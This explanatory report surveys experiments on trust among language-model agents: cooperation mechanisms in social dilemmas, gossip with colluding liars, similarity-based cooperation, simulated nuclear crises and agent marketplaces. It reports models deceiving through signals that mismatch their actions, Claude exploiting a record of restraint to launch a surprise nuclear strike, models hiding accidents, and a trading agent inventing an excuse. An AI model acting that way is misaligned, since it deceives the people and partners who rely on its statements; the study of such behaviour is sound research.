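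In this experiment, a **mediator** is a fixed rule, known to both agents, that chooses the move for any agent that delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| Alder's payoff | Birch delegates | Birch cooperates on its own | Birch defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Alder cooperates on its own** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
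| **Alder defects on its own** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never yields a lower payoff than the other two choices, and it yields a higher one when Birch delegates too. A mediator that only gives advice, as in a correlated equilibrium, could not achieve this. The rule is closer to the matching programs in a program equilibrium, except that one program moves for both agents, so neither has to read the other's code.

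A **contract** attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if every player signs it. For example, it might require an agent that defects to pay the other agent 2.

| Prisoner's Dilemma with contract | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Alder defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. Both agents also benefit from signing, because without the contract they would both defect and earn 1 each.

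Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that further rounds are likely enough. It is also still an equilibrium for every agent to defect, for example if they all expect the others to reject the contract. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another in practice.

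### What the six models did

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and then voted for every proposal it found acceptable. The software selected the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

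| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

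Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts had the highest average, but most of their lead came from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts, mediators and repetition were within seven points of one another, and repetition did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

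A badly designed mediator doesn't help. If it cooperates even for an agent that delegates alone, the other agent can defect without delegating and earn a payoff of 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium. Since the agents could all vote for the same proposal, one good design was often enough. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator, whereas nearly all agents signed the winning contract. Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts did better than mediators.

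Contracts can also move money from one agent to another, so some agents may lose even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when everyone contributes. Claude's results varied so much between repetitions that a few lopsided contracts could explain its low average.

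Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if owners gradually switched to the models that earned the highest payoffs. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the better earners grew over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the achieved gain fell from 7% to 2% as GPT-4o died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99–100%. An agent that exploits careless partners loses that source of payoff when they disappear. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen started as the second-best earner and finished second worst.

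This is good evidence that competition among these models favours cooperation once a mechanism is in place. But the simulation could select only from six existing models. None of them was built to exploit the mechanisms, and a developer with a financial incentive might build one for that purpose.

### Who runs the mediator?

In the experiments, software carried out the mediator's rule exactly and collected every payment, so the agents had no reason to doubt either. Outside the laboratory, someone has to guarantee both. Alder and Birch could each leave 2 units with an escrow program, but as with any deposit, the program would have to detect fakes, and the payment would have to be larger if it missed some.

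A mediator doesn't need to detect fakes if it controls the action. Alder and Birch could give it their inspection budgets and let it hire both inspectors, but they would then have to trust whoever runs the program not to change its rule or keep the money.

The operator's program can do all this without a person taking part in each deal, and the conference summary of *CoopEval* mentions "automated mediators" and "binding contracts". But both do more than signal, since the mediator moves on an agent's behalf and the contract takes money from an agent that defects. Repetition requires much less, because each agent only has to recognise its partner and remember what it did. Its 77% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 99% average after selection are therefore notable for two agents with no operator they both trust.

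### When partners change

Repetition lost much of its effect when the agents changed partners every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff was 1.77 with a fixed partner and 1.41 with changing partners and short records. With changing partners and long records it was 1.36, even though a long record contains the information an agent needs to tell a betrayal from a punishment.

The records deterred cooperation with bad partners but did little to encourage it with good ones. Models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet. Many records were bad from the start because all models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut in at least half of their first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

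Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled because they had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. Doubts about the partner's intentions appeared in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when agents saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. The second result is the opposite of what theory predicts, so the models were not simply weighing future payoffs.

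Reputation did much better in a Stag Hunt, in which agents earned 5 each by hunting stag together, 3 by hunting hare, and nothing by hunting stag alone. Average payoffs were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with short records and 4.33 with contracts. No agent gains by betraying a stag hunter in this game, so agents only need a partner's record to judge whether the partner will hunt stag. Contracts helped less because GPT-4o and Qwen still failed to coordinate reliably with them. A list of past deals might therefore help Alder more than a system of fines in the joint tent order, though Aumann's version of the game, which has a small reward for false promises, would be a harder test.

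### Gossip instead of a record

The software in *CoopEval* kept the records, so they were always accurate. Without a record-keeper, agents could tell one another what their partners did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ALIGN, a system in which agents post gossip that everyone can read.

Their main game pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5, and the two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient and meets someone else. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

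If the gossip is truthful and donors give only to agents with a clean reputation, an agent that gives up 1 now can expect 5 in the next round. If it values the next round at *g* times the present one, giving is worthwhile when 5*g* is at least 1, so *g* must be at least 0.2. There must also be no known last round, as in the repeated inspection bargain.

Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, and the other two gave 36% and 8% of the time. With gossip, and *g* set at 0.99, the eight models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. Changing *g* shows which models were responding to the incentive:

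| Model | *g* = 0.99 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models stopped giving when *g* fell below the threshold. GPT-4o mini kept giving even when it no longer benefited from doing so, so its giving seems more habitual than strategic.

Gossip costs nothing to send, and a recipient that will never meet the donor again gains little by telling the truth. It gains little by lying either, which may be why the agents' messages were mostly informative. An agent that wants to protect a partner or ruin a rival does have a reason to lie, so Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of malicious entrant:

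- **A silent cheat** never gave and never posted. The other agents gave to it less and less as reports of its behavior accumulated.
- **Two colluding liars** never gave, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the liars, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

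Agents can check gossip against their own experience, which limits how far a lie can spread, but a newcomer has no experience to check it against. If more agents lied, honest agents would also receive fewer truthful reports. ALIGN has no central judge, but it needs a channel that reaches every agent and identities that persist over time.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which digit meant good. Even when told, several models did worse than with ordinary gossip. Agents that gossip in words already share a vocabulary of approval and blame, which they would otherwise have to invent.

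These results look far better than those for reputation in *CoopEval*, but the games differ too much for a direct comparison. In ALIGN's game, an agent that gives up 1 gives the other agent 5, compared with 2 in *CoopEval*, and future payoffs count almost as much as present ones. A fair test would compare gossip and records in the same game.

### Partners that think alike

An agent can also learn how closely a partner's decisions resemble its own. Two copies of one model facing the same Prisoner's Dilemma may well make the same choice, so they would both earn 2 by cooperating or both earn 1 by defecting. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* how similar two agents must be to justify cooperating.

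Suppose Birch's agent has a probability *s* of making the same choice as Alder's, whatever that choice is. Otherwise it decides independently and cooperates with probability *p*. Alder's expected payoffs are then:

- **If Alder cooperates:** 2*s* + (1 − *s*) × 2*p*
- **If Alder defects:** *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 + 2*p*)

The expected payoff from cooperating minus the expected payoff from defecting is 2*s* − 1, which does not depend on *p*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *s* is at least 1/2. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and, with probability *s*, is matched by the partner's cooperation, which adds 2. If the partner's cooperation added 5, the threshold would fall to 1/5.

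The threshold also depends on what a dissimilar partner does. If Birch's agent does the opposite of Alder's whenever it doesn't match, cooperating earns 2*s* and defecting earns 3 − 2*s*, so the threshold for *s* is 3/4. A few models reasoned this way, but most assumed that a non-matching partner would defect.

Philosophers disagree about whether the calculation gives a reason to cooperate. **Evidential decision theory** recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent has chosen it. Alder's agent should therefore cooperate above the threshold, because its cooperating is evidence that a similar partner is cooperating too. **Causal decision theory** recommends the act that causes the best outcome. Alder's choice has no effect on Birch's, and defecting earns Alder 1 more whatever Birch's agent has chosen, so a causal reasoner defects even when *s* is 1.

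Two similar agents that follow the evidential view earn 2 each, while two that follow the causal view earn 1 each, which favours the evidential view. A causal theorist can reply that each cooperator would have earned 3 by defecting alone, so it did well because of its partner and not because it chose well. This reply is weaker when both agents run the same program on the same input, because there may then be only one decision to make, and neither copy can depart from it alone. Most agents are less alike, since their prompts and owners differ. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but they acknowledge that their threshold requires some degree of evidential reasoning.

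Even an evidential reasoner may not be able to tell from a record of matching choices how likely its partner is to cooperate if it does. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents have faced a thousand Prisoner's Dilemmas and both defected every time. Their choices match perfectly, but because neither has ever cooperated, the record is little evidence of what Birch's agent would do if Alder's cooperated.

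### How nine models responded

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage, and that the other agent had received the same information. Six of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. These six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, somewhat above the 50% threshold.

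The other three behaved differently:

- **GPT-5.4 mini** defected at every score. It reasoned causally, and at 100% it concluded that both agents would see that defecting was better and do so.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but never at 100%. Its reasoning switched between the evidential and causal arguments.
- **GPT-4o** chose more or less at random at every score, with a slight rise in cooperation as similarity increased.

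Several results suggest that the six models followed the evidential calculation. When Kundu and colleagues raised the value of a partner's cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at much lower scores, as the formula predicts. Gemini switched from defection to cooperation more sharply when it used more reasoning effort. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

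Other results don't fit the calculation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt contained only a statement that a score existed but was unavailable.

The models also had trouble with groups. In the three-player public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 from its own unit and another 0.5 for each partner that mirrors it. Its expected return is therefore 0.5 + *s*, so it at least breaks even once *s* reaches the threshold, which is again 1/2. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time at any score, and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity onwards.

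### Scores based on coin tosses

A real similarity score needs a source, such as a test that both agents have taken. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that their score came from one of ten sources. Some were relevant, such as questions about decision theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. For two others, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score showed only how often the results matched by chance.

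The source of the similarity scores made little difference, although the prompt urged the models to think hard about its relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from coins or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Trust based on matching coin tosses is unjustified, even if the partner turns out to cooperate.

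Kundu and colleagues then computed real similarity scores for pairs of the five models and had each pair play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The score was either the share of test questions on which the two models gave the same answer or each model's own judgement of how similar the other was. To make that judgement, a model read the other's answers and explanations but not its own earlier answers. The table shows average payoffs, where 1 means mutual defection and 2 means mutual cooperation.

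| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The exam questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed. Measured agreement was therefore low, and the models defected. When the models judged their similarity on the same exam for themselves, they rated one another as much more alike and cooperated because of this overestimate.

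Kundu and colleagues rank the moral-choice scores just above mediators for producing cooperation. But they compare the scores' result in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the mediators' average over all four *CoopEval* games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, similarity scores achieved 73% of the possible gain, less than repetition (77%), mediators (83%) or contracts (84%). Even this comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different models. The weak results with three players suggest that similarity would fall further behind in larger groups.

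Similarity scores also don't remove the reward for cheating. A contract makes defection unprofitable, but an agent that defects at every similarity score, as GPT-5.4 mini did, still earns 3 from any partner that cooperates because the score is high. If Birch knew which test Alder relied on, it could train its agent to give the same test answers as Alder's agent and still defect when they traded.

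## Crisis simulations in which signals are misread or lead to escalation

Misjudging the other side in a military crisis can lead to escalation. Researchers have used simulated crises to study how this happens when machines make some or all of the choices.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes an early wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. To show resolve, players changed how much freedom these weapons had. A weapon that can fire without permission ties its owner's hands by leaving less room to back down. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

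In 2024, Rivera and colleagues replaced the players with language models. Eight copies of the same model each led a nation for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to Stanford HAI (2024), all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

### A signal and an action every turn

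In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) separated what models announce from what they do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

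Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how credible its opponent was.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both came from a list of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000.
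4. The software revealed both actions and gave territory to the side that had escalated further. A lead of 5 points won the game.

Each model saw its opponent's signal and action together, one turn later. A false signal therefore could not mislead the opponent about the current turn. It could only affect the sender's reputation, which each model judged from a list of its opponent's last five signals and actions. Large nuclear surprises stayed on record for longer.

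### How often signals matched actions

Payne counted a signal as honest if it was within 50 points of the action. By this measure, GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's rate depended heavily on how far it escalated:

| Value of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less aggressive than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
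| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this. It explained one sudden nuclear attack by saying that its rivals expected restraint and "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

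The scoring exaggerates the contrast between low and high stakes, though. At the lower end of the scale, a model could announce a diplomatic protest (3), send troops across the border (50) and still count as honest. Among the nuclear options, the next step up is usually 75 to 150 points away, so even a one-step difference counts as a mismatch. Sorting the results by action also exaggerates the contrast, because a group of unusually aggressive actions will include many that went beyond what the model announced, just as the wettest days of the year will include many that were wetter than forecast.

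### A record of restraint

In one game, a model's record misled its opponent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were playing a scenario with a deadline at turn 20, in which losing meant the end of the regime. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 18, for example, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but chose a conventional assault (80). Gemini noticed the repeated gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and actions, and predicted that it would again stop short of nuclear weapons on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes on military targets (725), which a random accident turned into an attack on cities (1,000), and Gemini lost the game.

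On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, although its signal was honest. The signal could not have misled Gemini, which had to move before seeing it. Gemini was misled by GPT-5.2's past behavior, which was an accurate record of how it acted when there was still time to recover. GPT-5.2's stated reason for the strikes was that it was losing territory with one turn left.

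If Payne's match rates are also based on the action after any accident, they overstate deception in other games too. Accidents affected 46 turns and could only make an action more escalatory, so they would look like deliberate choices to do more than announced.

GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across the tournament. Its average action was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with deadlines. It reached the level of battlefield nuclear strikes (450) in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines. Its opponents treated its restraint as weakness, which was correct in open-ended games but wrong when time was running out. In another deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

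The deadlines may not explain all of this, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests the effect of a known end without alarming language. In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An attack ended 65% of 80 games when the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, and all 80 games when they knew there would be exactly ten. Knowing the end made conflict more likely, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

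### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne added accidents to simulate technical failures and disobeyed orders. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the lowest nuclear level (125), the software could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The probability was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of a misunderstanding. Only the model whose action had changed learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

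The prompt described each model's own accidents and invited it to consider explaining them, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some tried to benefit from the confusion. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude, by contrast, once expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

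Opposing models treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias" and sent unreliable signals. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

However, an agent is sometimes right to assume intent. Suppose accidents affect 10% of an opponent's nuclear-level actions, and the opponent deliberately goes beyond its signal 60% of the time. When its action exceeds its signal, the probability that an accident alone was responsible is 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If the opponent deliberately exceeds its signal only 10% of the time, that probability is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%. So when an agent that often deceives has a real accident, others have more reason to think it was deliberate.

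An explanation might not have helped much either. "That was an accident" is cheap talk, because an agent that escalated on purpose would also gain by saying it. To be believed, the agent might have to give back the territory it had just won. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment, a single sentence often helped two agents resume cooperation, but a slip there meant losing only a few points. In two of Payne's games, an accident led to all-out nuclear war on the final turn, when it was too late to explain.

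### Threats without retreat

Opponents usually did not back down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that" were followed by de-escalation 27% of the time. Without a comparable figure for conventional actions, these percentages can't show whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less likely to back down.

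Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to its pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. Territory went to the side that escalated further, so a side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded even more. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lose the country its allies or invite new challenges. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave in a crisis where both sides could gain from a compromise.

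### Does being believed speed up a war?

Payne also argues that when two sides both find each other credible, conflict can come faster. The evidence is the three games in which a model played against itself:

| Pair | How credible each found the other | First turn at a nuclear level | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
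| Gemini and Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the claim, but the GPT-5.2 game contradicts it. Two equally credible opponents played to the 40-turn limit and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The low-credibility pair reached a nuclear level first. Each pair played only one game, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios.

The Claude game also ended quickly for a reason that has little to do with mutual belief. By turn 5, one side was 3.95 points behind and close to losing. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy the other side's cities (850), while the other side made a smaller nuclear threat (350). The gap between the two threats was large enough to win the game.

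These games suggest that it matters what an agent has a reputation for. Opponents believed GPT-5.2 would do what it said, but in open-ended games it mostly said it would hold back. Fearon's and Kydd's theories treat showing resolve and showing good intentions as different problems, but a single credibility score combines them.

### What happened in 95% of the games

Payne's data clearly show mutual nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. In 20 of the 21, both sides at least raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, which is not the same as using them. Many news reports nevertheless gave the impression that the models nearly always choose nuclear war. Common Dreams, for example, reported that they "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios".

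The confusion started with Payne's own paper, which also gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling in its headline and quotes Payne giving it for tactical use. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says the models use battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely".

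Payne's count of nuclear use includes every game in which an action reached 450 or more. But two of the options above that level, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities, which a state can make without firing anything. Payne reports three such threats made when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If they occurred in three separate games, and neither side used one later in those games, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

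That would still be very high, but a game counts even if only one action in it crosses the threshold. Excluding final turns, Payne counted 28 of roughly 600 actions at 450 or above. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured single decisions by asking eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises, with different countries in the deciding role. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. If each decision were independent, a model that did so 8% of the time would do it at least once in 57% of ten-turn games, and a model at 23% would do it in 93%. An occasional choice can therefore appear in almost every long game.

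### Evidence about models or about people?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call Payne's work thoughtful but object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people provides evidence only about the models. This objection matters much less for studying whether AI agents can trust one another than for using such games to predict what governments will do.

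Their second argument is that training data could explain why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy, which are probably in that data, discuss threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn much more about the threats than about the doubts.

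Payne does not seem to have replied in print, but some of the paper's results bear on this argument. The three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, although their developers probably trained them on many of the same strategic texts. Payne suspects that later training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 its preference for restraint. The strategic texts may therefore explain why models escalate readily, but not when a particular model will escalate.

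*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some evidence that associations in the training text affect models' advice. Nine models advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game in which a strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the adviser's country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of trials in English and none in Japanese. When the prompt was in English and told the model which language to reason in, it recommended a strike in 93% of trials with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese reasoning. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the human toll or the morality of a strike, though the prompt mentioned neither.

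Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most trials in every language. One of them, GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in all of its English trials, even when its country was winning without one. Its open-ended games against Payne's other models would, on their own, have suggested the opposite.

### Changing the prompt

Elbaum and Panter argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that users can prevent much of the escalation themselves. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small Mistral model. In one version, they prompted each nation's agent to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

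In this experiment, all eight nations received the same instruction, but a government can prompt only its own agent. GPT-5.2's record in open-ended games suggests what may happen to an agent that is cautious when its rivals are not.

Even when the question stays the same, a model's behavior can be hard for a rival to predict. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, reordering the answer options each time, and the five responses agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often.

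### Letting the two sides talk

Chupilkin also ran a version in which the agents could send each other public messages, and the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Trust in those messages can't explain most of the drop. The agents wrote their first messages and made their first choices at the same time, and neither could read the other's message until the next round. Chupilkin's averages imply that all but about one of the wars in each version started in the first round.

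The agents were therefore less likely to attack before they had read any messages. They may have expected to resolve the conflict later, or writing to an audience may have made them more peaceful. Lorè and colleagues similarly found that some models played more steadily after reading irrelevant sentences. A fairer test of the messages would let agents talk before the first move and include some agents that lie.

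Neither Payne's nor Chupilkin's agents had a private channel. Leaders in real crises have used such channels to offer concessions they could not make in public. An experiment could give Payne's models a private channel and test whether they use it to admit an accident.

### Adding people

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played against a Russia controlled by an older ChatGPT model. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns.

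The AI never threatened to use nuclear weapons and stayed short of open conflict throughout, but its prompt penalized escalation, so this is weak evidence that models are cautious by nature. The AI instead pressured the alliance through ambiguity. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. It also invented a legal justification for the platform. The human players disagreed over whether to keep pushing or avoid a public defeat.

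The players found the AI's intentions hard to interpret, partly because it did not explain why it chose one action over another. Some also said its quick responses kept them under constant pressure. Russia specialists thought it was too measured to be realistic. They noted that it never tried direct talks between leaders, which Russia has often used in crises.

### Which failures better signals could prevent

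The misreadings in these games have different causes, and clearer communication would help with only some of them.

| Cause | Does the sender want the other side to understand? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | A penalty for false signals |
| Ambiguity | No | Inspection, or a demand for a specific answer |
| Accidents | Often, but it may prefer to seem dangerous | Evidence of the fault, or a costly step back |
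| Restraint read as weakness | Yes | A credible statement of where the restraint ends |
| Deadlines | Sometimes | An extension, or binding terms for the last turn |
| Speed | Often | A delay before actions take effect |

GPT-5.2's restraint is the clearest case in which both sides could have gained from a better signal. Gemini might have settled for a smaller lead if it had known that GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons rather than lose at the deadline. GPT-5.2 could have announced this, but an announcement alone would not have been credible after 18 turns in which it did less than it threatened.

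## Deployed agents and the work of human mediators

Agents have begun to trade real goods, but most large trials are still contests or simulations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions an international competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market of customer and business agents. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market and distinguishes deals that the platform records as complete from deals in which the seller owned the item, described it correctly and had not promised it to someone else.

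Some companies already use agents on one side of a deal. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, mention that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to bargain with human vendors, and that these deals take days instead of weeks or months. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, reports that Meta wants billions of its Muse agents to work together, but it is unclear what that will involve.

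### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers in a Slack channel and closed deals without asking the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods.

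Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run led to real swaps. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

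The people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. If owners can't recognise a worse deal afterwards, asking them to approve each one might not have protected them.

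The market was a weak test of trust. The traders worked for the same company and expected to meet, and Anthropic did little to make the market competitive or adversarial. One agent apologised for a slow reply with a made-up excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. This did no harm in a conversation about borrowing a dog for the day, but an agent that makes up such details might also report a factory inspection that never happened.

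### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its identity checks were weak. An agent could register with a single request, and a person then confirmed it by email and a post on X. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that people could also post as any agent through the site's exposed database.

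Li used timing to estimate which agents acted on their own. Most of them ran on software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent that nobody prompts should post fairly regularly. For each of 9,838 accounts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. The 15.3% figure may be too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts on only half of those occasions, at random, would have a ratio of about 0.71.

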